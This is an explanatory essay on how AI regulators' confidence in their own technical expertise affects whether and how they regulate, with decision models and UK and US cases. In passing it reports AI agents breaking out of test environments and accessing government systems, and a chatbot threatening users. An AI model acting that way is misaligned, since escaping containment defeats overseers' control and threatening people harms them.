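# How regulators' confidence in their own technical expertise shapes AI regulation

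## What technical self-confidence is and which decisions it can affect

Legislatures pass laws about artificial intelligence (AI), and regulators, the public bodies that legislatures set up to supervise a trade or technology, write more detailed rules and enforce them. Leaders of regulators often say that they do not understand AI well enough to do this. In September 2024 the US Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces campaign finance law, declined to write rules on AI in campaign ads, and its chairman cited the commission's lack of technical expertise as one reason.

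Technical self-confidence is an agency's estimate of how well it can understand a technology, write workable rules for it and check whether companies comply. The agency's estimate here means the beliefs of the people who decide on its behalf, such as the commissioners, the director or sometimes the head of one unit, and they may well disagree. The phrase is not an established term in research on regulation, and nobody seems to have measured this confidence among AI regulators and then followed what those regulators did.

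The definition has three parts because regulating has roughly three technical stages. Reuel, Soder and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, argue that governments need technical staff to set priorities, turn those priorities into concrete requirements and enforce them. An agency can be confident about one stage and not another. For example, the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, presumes that a general-purpose model (one with many possible uses) has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. An official can easily understand that threshold and write it into a rule, but checking whether a model exceeds it is harder. In 2024, Reuel and colleagues knew of no method for verifying whether a developer was training a large model at all, so an official would have been right to feel sure of the first two stages and unsure of the third.

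She would also have been in the same position as everyone else, because information about the benefits and risks of any emerging technology is limited at first, as *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026) points out. Officials tend to confuse this general lack of knowledge with their own agency's lack of knowledge, though hiring specialists is a much better remedy for the agency's.

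Actual expertise is how well the agency can do these things, whatever its leaders believe. Calibration is the match between how confident someone is and how often they are right, and an agency can be overconfident or underconfident. Before the Boeing 737 groundings, engineers at the US Federal Aviation Administration did not fully understand the risks of the flight-control software later implicated in the crashes, and the software passed as low-risk and escaped closer scrutiny. Reuel and colleagues, who describe the case, add that limited resources and industry pressure also contributed. More self-doubt might have helped if it had led the engineers to ask for a second look.

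The perceived expertise gap is the difference between the expertise an agency thinks it needs and the expertise it thinks it has. Its size depends a good deal on how the agency sees its task. For example, in the *Concurring Statement of Chairman Sean J. Cooksey*, the FEC's chairman argued that the commission lacked the expertise to design properly tailored rules for AI-generated ads. On that view of the task, the gap is large. The FEC's official notice of the same vote, *Artificial Intelligence in Campaign Ads* (2024), does not mention expertise. It treats the existing ban on fraudulent misrepresentation as "technology neutral", so the ban applies to a fake made with AI as it would to a forged letter. On this view, the gap is close to nothing, because staff who know campaign law can apply the ban without knowing much about AI.

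### Regulators, legislatures and safety institutes

A regulator has only the powers that a legislature gives it, however much technical expertise it has. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, advises that a regulator needs clear objectives, with functions and powers linked to them. Congress allowed the FEC to make rules only as far as they are necessary to carry out the campaign finance statute. On fraud, that statute covers two narrow things. A candidate or his agents may not pose as another candidate or party in a damaging way, and nobody may pose as a candidate's or party's representative to raise money. Cooksey concluded that a deepfake showing an opponent saying something he never said goes well beyond those terms and is more like defamation, which is a matter for state courts.

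The standard justification for delegating to agencies, according to Tai's *A Reverse Rationale for Reliance on Regulators*, is that they can obtain information that political leaders cannot. In Tai's own model, by contrast, an agency can be useful because it keeps leaders from receiving or acting on information from outsiders. If the standard justification is right, an agency that professes ignorance is saying it lacks what Congress or Parliament created it to provide, which makes the admission more awkward for a regulator than for a politician.

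An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and usually has no power to make or enforce rules. Britain's was the first. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) states that the institute "is not a regulator", will not declare any system safe and will not hold responsibility for decisions to release a model. It has since become the AI Security Institute, but these limits remain. In November 2026 the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee warned in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee the institute access to new models before release, or action when its assessment differs from a company's. The committee wrote that the Government, accountable to Parliament, must decide which risks society should accept. Ministers have moved some way towards legal powers. *Britain is quietly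 seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) describes a clause they proposed in October that would let the government inspect AI companies and test their platforms.

The American counterpart is part of the Commerce Department. A bill to put it into law cleared a House committee in June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The EU's AI Office also employs people who study advanced models, but it counts as a regulator because it belongs to the European Commission and enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models.

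### Confidence apart from expertise, authority, resources and will

Technical self-confidence is one of five things an agency may have or lack, and it can have any one of them without the others. The table illustrates this with an invented toy-safety agency and a new doll that talks to children through a chatbot. In each row, the agency has one of the five and lacks the other four.

| What the agency has | What that looks like |
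| --- | --- |
| Technical self-confidence | The director is sure that her inspectors can test the doll's conversation. They cannot, no law lets them try, there is no budget and no minister wants a rule. |
| Actual expertise | Two inspectors built chatbots in their last jobs and could test the doll well. The director does not believe it, and she has no powers, money or backing. |
| Legal authority | The toy law plainly covers the doll. Nobody at the agency can test it or thinks they can, the budget is empty and ministers have other worries. |
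| Resources | The agency has an unspent fund for new equipment. It has no power over dolls, no minister behind it and nobody who knows, or claims to know, what to buy. |
| Political will | The minister has promised parents a rule by spring. The agency has no powers, money or specialists, and no illusions about any of this. |

No real case completely separates expertise, legal authority and funding, but some come close. Britain's institute has expertise without authority. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) credit it with bringing top technical talent into government on lower salaries than the private sector pays, but note that it cannot compel companies to share their models. Some of the national authorities that supervise AI under the EU Act have legal powers but, depending on the country, "limited to no technical expertise in AI assessment",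 according to *Designing a Boundary Negotiating Artifact for Collaborative Socio-Technical Sense-Making* (2026). Regulators can also lack money. Tech Monitor reported that another Commons committee found the £10 million the previous British government had given regulators for AI "clearly insufficient".

A regulator can be willing to act without having the authority to do so. In June 2023, Dara Lindenbaum, then chair of the FEC, agreed with a colleague that the commission had no jurisdiction over deepfake ads but voted for the petition to regulate them anyway (Roll Call, *FEC deadlocks on whether to govern deepfake campaign ads*, 2023).

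*An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) rates an oversight body's legal authority on one scale and its resources and expertise on another. Because the second scale combines money and knowledge, an agency with a full budget but few experts is hard to rate.

### The four decisions

Self-confidence could plausibly affect four decisions, which usually come in this order.

An agency starts by deciding whether to claim authority over a technology. Statutes older than the technology rarely settle the matter, so officials have some room to interpret them. In 2024, for example, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasters, maintained that it could require AI disclosures in on-air political ads. The Federal Election Commission argued that the FCC had no such jurisdiction, and its chairman said his own agency lacked the power to write AI rules (Axios,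 2024). An agency that expects to be able to handle a technology has more reason to read an unclear statute broadly.

The next decision is whether to adopt a rule. The advocacy group Public Citizen petitioned the FEC in July 2023, and the commission voted unanimously to seek public comment and received more than 2,000 comments. Fourteen months after the petition, it voted against opening a rulemaking. Doubt can matter here because an agency unsure of a rule's effects has to weigh the harm of a bad rule against the harm of having none. The agency can also try to learn more first. Stephenson (2007), in *Bureaucratic Decision Costs and Endogenous Agency Expertise*, modelled how the difficulty of adopting a rule changes an agency's incentive to learn more.

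Deciding what kind of rule to make is a separate choice. On the day it turned down the petition, the FEC adopted an interpretive rule, which explains how existing regulations apply (*Commission approves Notification of Disposition, Interpretive Rule on artificial intelligence*, 2024). Other agencies choose between precise limits and broad standards, or leave much of the checking to outside auditors. These options require different amounts of knowledge. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes an argument that regulators must collect more detailed knowledge when rules are more prescriptive and industries more complex, and that this knowledge can quickly go stale. An agency that doubts its expertise might therefore still regulate, but with vaguer rules.

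Last, the agency has to enforce the rules it has adopted. Officials decide whom to investigate, which company claims to challenge, and whether to bring a case against a firm that knows its own systems far better than they do. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that the success of the AI Act's enforcement ultimately depends on the institutional capacity of the authorities in charge. Self-confidence may matter as much as capacity here, since officials who expect to lose the technical argument have a reason not to open a case. That is an inference, and it would be hard to test because unopened cases leave little evidence.

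Different bodies sometimes make these four decisions. In the EU, legislators largely settled the first three when they wrote the AI Act, which left national authorities mainly with the fourth.

### When the idea applies to legislators and governors

Much of what people call AI regulation is made without agency rulemaking. More than a dozen US states enacted laws on AI in campaign advertising in 2024, according to the FEC's *Statement on Interpretive Rule Regarding 52 USC 30124* (2024). Legislators wrote those laws, and in most states a governor can sign or veto a bill.

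Technical self-confidence applies to legislators and governors when they have to judge technical content themselves. A legislator who must define a deepfake or pick a training threshold relies on her own understanding or her staff's, as an agency does. A governor who vetoes a bill because he thinks its technical definitions are wrong does the same. The concept does not apply when they decide on party lines or on a principle that requires no knowledge of AI. It also does not cover a legislature's view of an agency's competence, because that is confidence in someone else's expertise.

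Self-doubt may affect legislators differently. A legislature that doubts its own expertise can pass a general law and leave the details to an agency, so its doubt can lead to more regulation. An agency has fewer bodies to defer to, though it can defer to the legislature. Cooksey wanted the FEC to wait for direction from Congress. But a bill then before Congress would have made the FEC responsible for defining AI-generated content, so each body could have waited indefinitely for the other.

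### Rival explanations

An agency that stays out of AI may have reasons unrelated to its opinion of its own skills. Five of them recur.

Politics is the most obvious influence on regulators' decisions other than technical self-confidence. Commissioners act or hold back according to their party and the wishes of whoever appointed them. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Generated Deepfake Campaign Ads Escape Regulators' Scrutiny* reported that the FEC's June 2023 vote split along party lines, although both sides had the same staff and expertise. Agencies may also lack legal authority, or fear that a court will rule that they lack it. Industry pressure can stop or reshape a rule, and the firms applying the pressure often have the technical knowledge that the agency needs. Officials also want to keep their standing with courts, legislators and the public, which a visible failure damages. Finally, a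 recent disaster can force an agency to act however little it knows. The Commons committee's case for AI legislation opens with incidents in which AI agents broke out of test environments and accessed government systems.

These explanations can overlap with self-doubt in a single decision. Cooksey gave four grounds for rejecting the petition: unclear statutory authority, policy considerations such as the lack of technical expertise, a preference for handling cases one by one, and free speech. He called each one sufficient, so taken at his word, he would have voted the same way even with ample technical expertise. His statement shows that he professed self-doubt but gives no reason to think the doubt changed the outcome.

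Politics can also explain the form of a rule. Nou argues in *Agency Self-Insulation Under Presidential Review* that US executive agencies can shield a decision from the president by making it harder to review. An agency that chooses a modest-looking instrument therefore does not necessarily doubt its technical expertise.

### Signs of self-confidence

Nobody can observe an agency's confidence directly, and the available signs all have flaws. Self-assessments are the most systematic. In a December 2025 survey of 148 financial supervisors, cited by S&P Global, 54% reported insufficient capability to assess or oversee AI tools. That figure reflects the respondents' beliefs, which depend on what each thinks adequate oversight requires. Results also depend on who completes the assessment and what it covers. *The AI Regulatory Capability Framework and Self-Assessment Tool* lets a regulator rate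 itself as a whole, by regulatory stage or by single activity, and a good overall score could hide a very weak enforcement team.

Interviews give more detail, and officials may speak more frankly when they are anonymous. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, interviewed regulators for *Common Regulatory Capacity for AI*. But interview studies cover few people, who may not be the ones making the decisions, and officials who hope a study will bring money or help have a reason to emphasize what their regulator lacks.

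Public statements overstate regulators' technical confidence in some cases and understate it in others. *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance* (2025) describes regulatory agencies as "accustomed to projecting confidence and control", which suggests that much of their doubt never becomes public. Officials explaining why they will not regulate have an incentive to understate their confidence, because ignorance is a respectable excuse. Legislators who want a law have an incentive to sound sure. In June 2026, a member of the House of Lords who was urging the government to introduce an AI law told colleagues, "We know what to do" (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

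Hiring requests reflect budgets and pay as well as an agency's confidence in its own expertise. They still look like more solid evidence of that confidence, because an agency has to give something up to ask for specialists. *Law Proofing the Future* cites a severe shortage of AI specialists in the US federal government and uncompetitive salaries, so a long list of vacancies may show only that nobody took the jobs. An agency under a spending cap may not request specialists even if it thinks it needs them, and the agencies that understand AI least may not know that they need any.

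## How self-doubt enters the decision to regulate

An agency considering a rule can err by adopting one that does net harm (an error of action) or by failing to adopt one that would have done net good (an error of inaction). Its leaders rarely know enough to rule out either error, so they rely on their staff's advice, and how much weight they give it depends on how competent they think the staff are.

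### A worked example

Suppose an agency is considering a rule on AI-generated ads. If the rule is necessary, it does 10 units of good. If it is unnecessary, it does 10 units of harm, because it burdens honest advertisers without stopping anyone else. Either way, adopting it has an enactment cost of 1 unit for procedure, staff time and litigation. The agency's leaders initially think there is a 40% chance that the rule is necessary. Its expected value is then 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 10 − 1 = −3, so they don't adopt it. They would need to be more than 55% sure that the rule was necessary for it to be worth adopting.

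The staff then report that the rule is necessary. Suppose the leaders think that their staff get such questions right 60% of the time, whether or not the rule is necessary. The chance that the rule is necessary and the staff recommend it is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. The chance that it is unnecessary and the staff recommend it by mistake is 0.6 × 0.4, which is also 0.24. The leaders' estimate therefore rises to 50%, the rule is worth −1 and they do not adopt it. If they think the staff are right 80% of the time, the two chances are 0.32 and 0.12, so their estimate rises to about 73%, the rule is worth about +3.5 and they adopt it. Only the leaders' opinion of the staff differs between the two cases. They adopt the rule if they think the staff are right more than about 65% of the time.

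Whether the leaders were wise to act depends on the agency's actual expertise. If the staff are right only 60% of the time, leaders who trust them at 80% are overconfident: they expect to gain 3.5 from a rule that loses 1 on average. If the staff are right 80% of the time but the leaders trust them at 60%, they pass up a rule worth 3.5. Underconfidence leads to the larger loss in this example, but the result depends on the numbers chosen. If an unnecessary rule did 20 units of harm instead of 10, overconfidence would lose 6 and underconfidence only about 0.8. Researchers can study how often officials make each mistake with surveys that test officials' knowledge as well as ask how sure they are.

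Self-doubt can lead an agency to regulate as well as to hold back. Suppose its leaders start out 70% sure that a rule is necessary, and the staff report that it is not. Leaders who think the staff are right 80% of the time lower their estimate to 37% and drop the rule. Leaders who think the staff are right only 60% of the time lower it to 61% and adopt the rule against the staff's advice. An agency with little faith in its own expertise relies more on its prior beliefs, so self-doubt makes a rule more likely if the agency already believed that AI was dangerous.

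Besides doubting whether their staff understand the problem, the leaders might doubt that the agency can write a workable rule or check compliance. Suppose they trust the staff at 80% but expect to catch so few offenders that a necessary rule would do 5 units of good instead of 10. The rule's value then drops from about +3.5 to just below zero, so they don't issue it even though they are fairly sure that action is needed. This agency could hire inspectors, while one that doubts its diagnosis needs better evidence or a second opinion, such as a similar rule in a comparable country.

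This calculation works only if the leaders can put a number on the odds. Economists use the term Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, for cases where people can list the possible events but cannot assign probabilities to them. *Dark Speculation* (2025) argues that the most advanced AI is harder still, because nobody can imagine all the relevant events. If the leaders can say only that the chance is between 30% and 80%, the rule could be worth anything from −5 to +5, and they cannot use the calculation to decide whether to adopt it.

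### How much an agency tries to learn

The example held the staff's accuracy fixed, but an agency can improve it by spending time and money on research. Stephenson's 2007 model is about this choice. An agency must decide whether to adopt a regulation, such as a ban on asbestos, whose true effect is *b*. At first it knows only the possible values of *b* and how likely each one is. It chooses the probability *p* that its research will reveal *b* exactly, and if the research fails, it learns nothing. The research cost *c(p)* rises more and more steeply as *p* approaches certainty. The agency then decides whether to regulate, and incurs an enactment cost *k* if it does.

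An agency that has learned *b* regulates only if *b* is greater than *k*, so it gets *b* − *k* or zero, whichever is larger. An agency that has learned nothing has to go by the average effect, E[*b*], and gets E[*b*] − *k* or zero, whichever is larger. Before it starts its research, then, the agency expects to end up with

*p* × E[max(*b* − *k*, 0)] + (1 − *p*) × max(E[*b*] − *k*, 0) − *c(p)*.

It keeps investing until a little more research would cost as much as it is worth. Setting the derivative with respect to *p* to zero gives

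*c′(p)* = E[max(*b* − *k*, 0)] − max(E[*b*] − *k*, 0).

The right-hand side is the value of learning, or how much better off the agency is deciding with knowledge than without it. The higher this value, the more research the agency does.

A rule with a 70% chance of being worth +10 and a 30% chance of being worth −10 has an average effect of +4. The table gives the value of learning for such a rule at four enactment costs.

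| Enactment cost | Expected payoff if the agency learns the truth | Expected payoff if it learns nothing | Value of learning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 6.3 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| 4 | 4.2 | 0 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 3.5 | 0 | 3.5 |
| 9 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 |

Information is useful only if it might change the agency's decision, and it is most likely to do so when the decision is close. The value of learning therefore peaks when the enactment cost equals the average effect, because an uninformed agency is then indifferent between regulating and doing nothing. At a cost of 1, an uninformed agency would regulate anyway, so research helps only by preventing a mistaken regulation. Raising the cost toward the average effect makes the agency less sure about regulating and gives it more reason to do research.

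Beyond the peak, raising the enactment cost has the opposite effect: an agency that would do nothing when ignorant learns less, because its findings become less likely to justify a rule. The agency in the worked example gave the rule a 40% chance of being necessary, so the rule's average effect was −2 and the agency's default was to do nothing. Learning is worth 3.6 to that agency when the enactment cost is 1 but only 2 when the cost is 5. More procedure therefore leads to less research, which makes the agency more likely to stay ignorant and do nothing. This effect could build up over years if knowledge from one decision helped with the next, but Stephenson modelled only a single decision.

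Other institutions often create enactment costs. Under "hard look" review, American courts can strike down a rule unless the agency examined the relevant data and gave a satisfactory explanation. The White House also reviews major rules through its Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, which can delay them for a long time. Defenders of hard look review think it makes agencies learn more, and critics think it diverts money from research to lawyers. Stephenson showed that even if both are wrong, the added cost of tougher review strengthens the incentive to do research for an agency inclined to regulate and weakens it for an agency inclined not to.

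Congress can also discourage inaction by writing a statute that presumes action is necessary and requires a burdensome justification for not acting. In the model, this works like a negative enactment cost. The 40% agency gains the most from learning when its enactment cost is −2, where learning is worth 4.8. Stephenson found that a legislature as sceptical of the rule as the agency might still want to do this to get the agency to learn more.

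Oversight also affects what work an agency does. In *Regulatory Quality Under Imperfect Oversight*, Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson (2007) modelled an overseer who can veto rules but sees only some of the agency's effort. The agency puts too much effort into work the overseer can see and too little into the rest, although its rules may still be better than they would be without oversight. An AI regulator in this position might commission a long impact assessment and neglect the slower task of learning how the systems work.

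Stephenson's model does not include self-confidence. He uses "expertise" to mean the probability of learning the relevant information, and the agency in his model chooses that probability, so it cannot misjudge it. It also never mistakes a guess for a finding. If an agency can be wrong about its own abilities, the effect depends on which ability it misjudges. An agency that thinks its research is half as likely to succeed as it really is will treat a value of learning of 4.2 as though it were 2.1, and do less research. It will then know less, which will make its low opinion of itself look accurate. An agency that overrates what it already knows will also do little research, because it sees nothing left to find out. Research should be highest at an agency that thinks it does not understand AI yet but could. Leaders who say "we don't understand this" might mean that they could learn or that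 they have given up, and the two should lead to very different budgets.

Leaders may also discount their staff's advice for reasons other than competence. In Gailmard and Patty's *Slackers and Zealots* (2007), only some officials care about policy, and expertise takes effort to acquire but is worth little outside government. Only the officials who care about policy make that effort, and only if they have job security and some freedom to shape decisions, which is their reward. The model implies that an agency's experts will tend to have strong views. A commissioner whose AI specialists tell her that a rule is necessary may trust their knowledge of the technology but still discount their advice, because people who worry about AI are more likely to have become AI specialists in government.

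### Blame for the two errors

Agency leaders also care about what happens to them after a mistake, and they may suffer more for one kind of mistake than another. The best-known case is the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell new drugs. In *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas* (2007), Carpenter and Ting use the statistical terms Type I error for approving a bad product and Type II error for rejecting or delaying a good one. Their Type I example is Vioxx, an arthritis drug that its maker withdrew in 2004 after a trial linked it to heart attacks and strokes. An FDA epidemiologist suggested that its use had caused between 27,000 and 55,000 deaths. Their Type II example is the late arrival in America of beta-blockers, a class of heart drugs. Deaths from a missing drug are much harder to count than deaths from a drug in use. One critic estimated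 that the delay to a single beta-blocker caused more than 10,000 deaths a year, but Carpenter and Ting note that he used no rigorous statistical method and that they know of no replication.

Henry Miller, who worked at the FDA from 1979 to 1994, argues that officials respond to this difference. According to NCPA's *FDA Interest vs Public Interest*, a think tank's summary of his views, approving a harmful drug brings media attacks and congressional investigations, while rejecting a good one usually goes unnoticed. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay the Introduction of New Drugs* adds that mistakes about good drugs do not correct themselves, since no identifiable problem ever appears. Both pages come from critics of the FDA and rely mostly on Miller's experience. The blame is not always so one-sided. Carpenter and Ting describe how patient advocates pushed hard for faster approvals in the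 1990s, partly because of HIV, and how new regulations in 1992 and 1997 let companies rely on earlier but less conclusive signs that a drug worked.

In the formal model, fear of blame leads the regulator to demand higher quality than would satisfy the firm. This margin can be read as the extra assurance that a legislature afraid of a disaster would want. Raising it reduces bad approvals but increases mistaken rejections. The regulator makes both errors because it knows less than the firm. It would make neither if it knew as much as the firm and could run its own experiments.

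The FDA's lesson does not transfer directly to AI regulators, because companies can release most AI products without approval, while a new drug stays off the American market until the FDA approves it. A visible AI disaster would therefore usually follow from a regulator's inaction, and the harm from a bad rule would be harder to see. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists compliance costs that favour large firms, barriers to open-source development and research that nobody pursues, and notes that nobody can count innovations that never happened.

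Miller's logic probably does not carry over directly to AI, where it would predict that regulators are too eager to regulate. The FDA is easy to blame because it approves each drug, whereas most chatbots are released without any agency's approval, and an agency that never claimed authority over them can say they were someone else's responsibility. Companies that dislike an AI rule, however, know who wrote it and can go to court.

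In the worked example, the leaders had to be more than 55% sure that the rule was necessary. If they also expect to lose 10 units through blame for adopting an unnecessary rule, they have to be 70% sure, and they will act on a staff report only if their trust in the staff is about 78%, instead of 65%. If they instead expect to lose 10 units through blame for failing to adopt a necessary rule, they need to be only 37% sure. They would then regulate at their initial estimate of 40%, without advice, although the rule is worth −3 to the public. A disaster that makes inaction look negligent could therefore lead an agency to act without any increase in its confidence.

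Regulators' self-doubt is difficult to infer from their behaviour. Leaders who are 75% confident in their staff but fear blame for a bad rule will hold back from regulating, and so will leaders who are 60% confident and don't fear blame. Both might say they held back because they lack expertise.

### The case for restraint and the reply

In *Law Proofing the Future*, the law professor Gregory Dickinson argues that self-doubt can also be a good reason to leave a technology alone. He starts from the economist Friedrich Hayek's argument that much of the knowledge in a society is scattered among individuals, who often cannot put it into words. To regulate self-driving cars well, legislators would need to understand the sensors and software, which is already hard. They would also need to know how much risk people in different places will accept and how they trade convenience against safety. Dickinson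 thinks no central body could ever collect that last kind of information. Scientists have studied alcohol for at least a century, yet experts still disagree about whether moderate drinking is good or bad for people. He doubts that legislators can do better with generative AI.

He also thinks mistakes in law last because agencies are slow to make and revise rules. A rule may be out of date by the time it takes effect, yet people can still be punished for breaking it. He would rather let innovation proceed and have courts apply the general law of fraud, negligence and contract to harms as they happen. The FEC took a similar approach to AI campaign ads.

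Dickinson and Stephenson disagree about whether research can help. In Stephenson's model, an agency that spends enough will probably learn the rule's true effect. In Dickinson's view, an agency cannot learn some of what it needs to know however much it spends, so hiring specialists would only make it feel surer of itself. That is a serious objection to rules that try to fine-tune how people use a technology, because such rules depend on preferences and local conditions. It is a weaker objection to a rule based on, for example, whether a model helps people build a biological weapon. Testers can investigate that, and the answer does not depend much on anyone's risk preferences.

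The main reply is that leaving a technology alone is also a choice made in ignorance. Dickinson asks whether a law against deepfake political ads does more good by preventing deception than harm by discouraging parody, and answers that no one knows. But then no one knows whether voters are better off without the law either. Governments set drinking ages and drink-driving limits long before scientists had settled how a daily glass of wine affects the heart. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written with guidance from more than 100 independent experts, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which acting too early can entrench ineffective measures, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed to serious harm. Dickinson could answer that restraint does not mean doing nothing, because general law still applies in the meantime. General law works best when the victims are identifiable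 and a court can compensate them, and works badly when the harm is irreversible or too large for the responsible company to pay for.

Regulators who know little may also have reason to regulate in order to learn. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) separate substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from process rules, which govern how they do it, for example by requiring them to register large models or report incidents. They accept that limited scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner. They point out that evidence about AI does not automatically accumulate while governments wait, because companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on what went wrong after its Bing chatbot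 threatened some users in 2023. A duty to report such incidents makes it easier for an agency to learn, and so helps one caught in the trap Stephenson describes.

The idea has support from people who have asked for strong evidence before strong rules. A 2024 article with Rishi Bommasani as first author argued that a risk should meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt highly committal policy, a position Casper and colleagues criticised. The following year, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommended policies that generate evidence, and counted prediction, modelling and adversarial testing as evidence alongside harms that have already happened. California's governor had requested that work in September 2024, the month he vetoed an AI safety bill and called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science".

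The downside of registration is larger than Casper and colleagues suggest. They treat it as practically negligible because, in their view, the worst case is that some companies fill in unnecessary forms. But an agency also has to spend time and resources enacting a process rule, and somebody has to read the reports and recognise the alarming ones. An agency that is right to doubt its expertise may collect many reports and learn little from them.

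Setting substantive limits may also take less knowledge than it seems to. *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) models a regulator that cannot know what a developer will learn about a risky technology, how fast, or whether it will learn anything. In this model, the policy that does best in the worst case charges the developer a fixed fee at the start, then lets it experiment freely up to a hard limit. A developer that gets bad news before reaching the limit has its own reasons to give up. The limit guards against a developer that stays just hopeful enough to continue when the public would be better off if it stopped. The regulator does not need to see the developer's research, but it does need its own view of how dangerous the technology is likely to be, and if it can learn more, it should move the limit as that view changes. It also has to be able to tell when a developer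 has reached the limit, which would be as hard as checking the AI Act's threshold if the limit were on the size of a training run.

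## How regulators rate their own expertise, and how accurate they are

British regulators have said a good deal since 2022 about how they rate their own expertise. But nobody seems to have tested whether AI regulators rate themselves accurately, so the evidence on accuracy comes from studies of climate officials, national security officials and Swedish politicians.

### What British regulators report

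Britain has left most AI regulation to its existing regulators, each in its own field, so a lot depends on their abilities. *Common Regulatory Capacity for AI* (2022) is the Alan Turing Institute's study of those abilities for the government's Office for AI. According to the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the researchers wanted to build a survey to track how ready every UK regulator was for AI. They found no single list of UK regulators, so they compiled one, ranging from the Bank of England to the Farriers Registration Council, which registers people who shoe horses. They then held in-depth interviews with staff at small, medium and large regulators with different remits, and piloted the survey.

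Regulators of every size reported significant gaps across the regulatory system, in their own organisations and among individual staff. Regulators coordinated too little and did not share a vocabulary. One interviewee complained that people were "talking about the same thing but in different ways". Staff lacked knowledge and skills, and regulators found it hard to attract and keep people who had them.

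Interviewees mentioned the organisational gap most often. The researchers described it as a lack of absorptive capacity, an organisation's ability to find, understand and use outside knowledge. A regulator might employ an analyst who understands chatbots well and still have little absorptive capacity because nobody consults her about chatbot complaints. Interviewees largely blamed weak senior leadership and thought that leaders, whose opinion of the agency's competence helps decide whether it acts, needed technical training.

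The study is an imperfect measure of regulators' confidence in their technical expertise. Its definition of readiness covers both regulating AI and using AI in a regulator's own work, such as choosing which restaurants to inspect for hygiene, and a regulator could be good at one and bad at the other. The interviews also predate ChatGPT. The Institute had something to gain from finding gaps, since it recommended a shared hub at a politically independent centre of excellence in AI, a description that fits the Institute itself. But regulators told the researchers that they wanted a neutral research organisation in that role, so the Institute probably didn't invent the demand.

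The government cited the study in its white paper on AI regulation, according to the AI Standards Hub, a partnership that includes the Institute. In February 2024 the government announced £10 million to "jumpstart" regulators' AI capabilities. *£10m for UK regulators to 'jumpstart' AI capabilities* (Tarran, 2024) asked whether this would answer critics who thought the government had been too slow to equip regulators. Britain has more than 95 regulators, so an equal split would have given each about £105,000 at most.

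The UK government also asked key regulators to publish their approach to AI by 30 April 2024. According to its *Regulators' strategic approaches to AI* (2024), each had to explain its current capability "as compared with their assessment of requirements". In effect, each regulator had to state publicly how far it thought its expertise fell short.

Ofcom (2024), which regulates broadcasting, telecoms and online safety, reported having over 100 technology experts, about 60 of them in AI. Some had built AI tools, such as software that estimates a person's age from an image. Ofcom gave no figure for how many experts it needed. It wrote that it continually reviews its capabilities "to ensure we have the expertise we need", which suggests it thought it had nearly enough experts.

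The Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC), which enforces discrimination law, gave nearly the opposite answer. Smulian, in *Equalities watchdog expresses concern at its limited ability to respond*, quotes its complaint that the government had provided no additional resources. The commission had no plans to write dedicated guidance on the government's AI principles, because doing more on them would have meant moving money it had already committed. It did plan to work on AI in recruitment and on police use of facial recognition. The shortage it gave as its reason for not writing the guidance was of money rather than understanding.

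The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety, treated AI like the new technologies it had handled before. It called itself experienced at helping the country adapt to new technology, and promised to work to understand AI's effects "as with any new technology". The medicines regulator, the MHRA, expected the companies it regulates to use AI more to generate evidence, and wrote that it needed to understand the impact to keep regulating effectively.

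These answers have no common scale, since Ofcom counted specialists, the EHRC wrote about its budget and HSE pointed to its track record. Ofcom sounds more confident than the EHRC, but ranking the regulators more finely would be guesswork.

Ofcom has since sounded more confident in its expertise. In 2025 it reported more than 100 technology experts and around 60 in AI, the same numbers as the year before. Its work was growing, as the share of British adults who reported using AI tools rose from 31% in 2024 to 54% in the latest survey. By June 2026, Ofcom (2026) claimed "a deep understanding" of how its sectors use AI. Its own experts test safety technology in its lab, and in one experiment they examined how far people can remove the watermarks that identify AI-generated images.

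This confidence has not made Ofcom keen on new rules. In the same document, which it wrote in response to a government request to show how regulators were supporting economic growth, Ofcom says it has "a bias against intervention". It is still ready to enforce the law, and describes itself as the first national regulator to open a formal investigation into X's Grok chatbot. But the Online Safety Act, which gave Ofcom new powers over such services, may explain this enforcement better than confidence does.

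The other three regulators have sounded more modest. HSE has since described itself as "building our capability and experience in AI". The MHRA set up a National Commission of AI leaders, clinicians and regulators to advise it on a new framework for AI in healthcare, according to the Professional Standards Authority's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). The EHRC wrote in its *Strategic plan 2025–2028* that its budget had decreased since 2010 while its duties had expanded.

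In 2023, Members of Parliament had a much lower opinion of regulators' expertise than Ofcom has of its own. UKTN's *Just 6% of MPs trust regulators to govern AI, survey finds* reported a YouGov poll of 108 MPs that year, in which only 6% thought existing regulators had the skills or expertise to handle AI. The figure was 7% among Conservatives and 6% among Labour MPs. The poll predates the £10 million and the 2024 statements. It also measured MPs' confidence in regulators rather than regulators' confidence in themselves, and many of the MPs may have had little idea what regulators could do.

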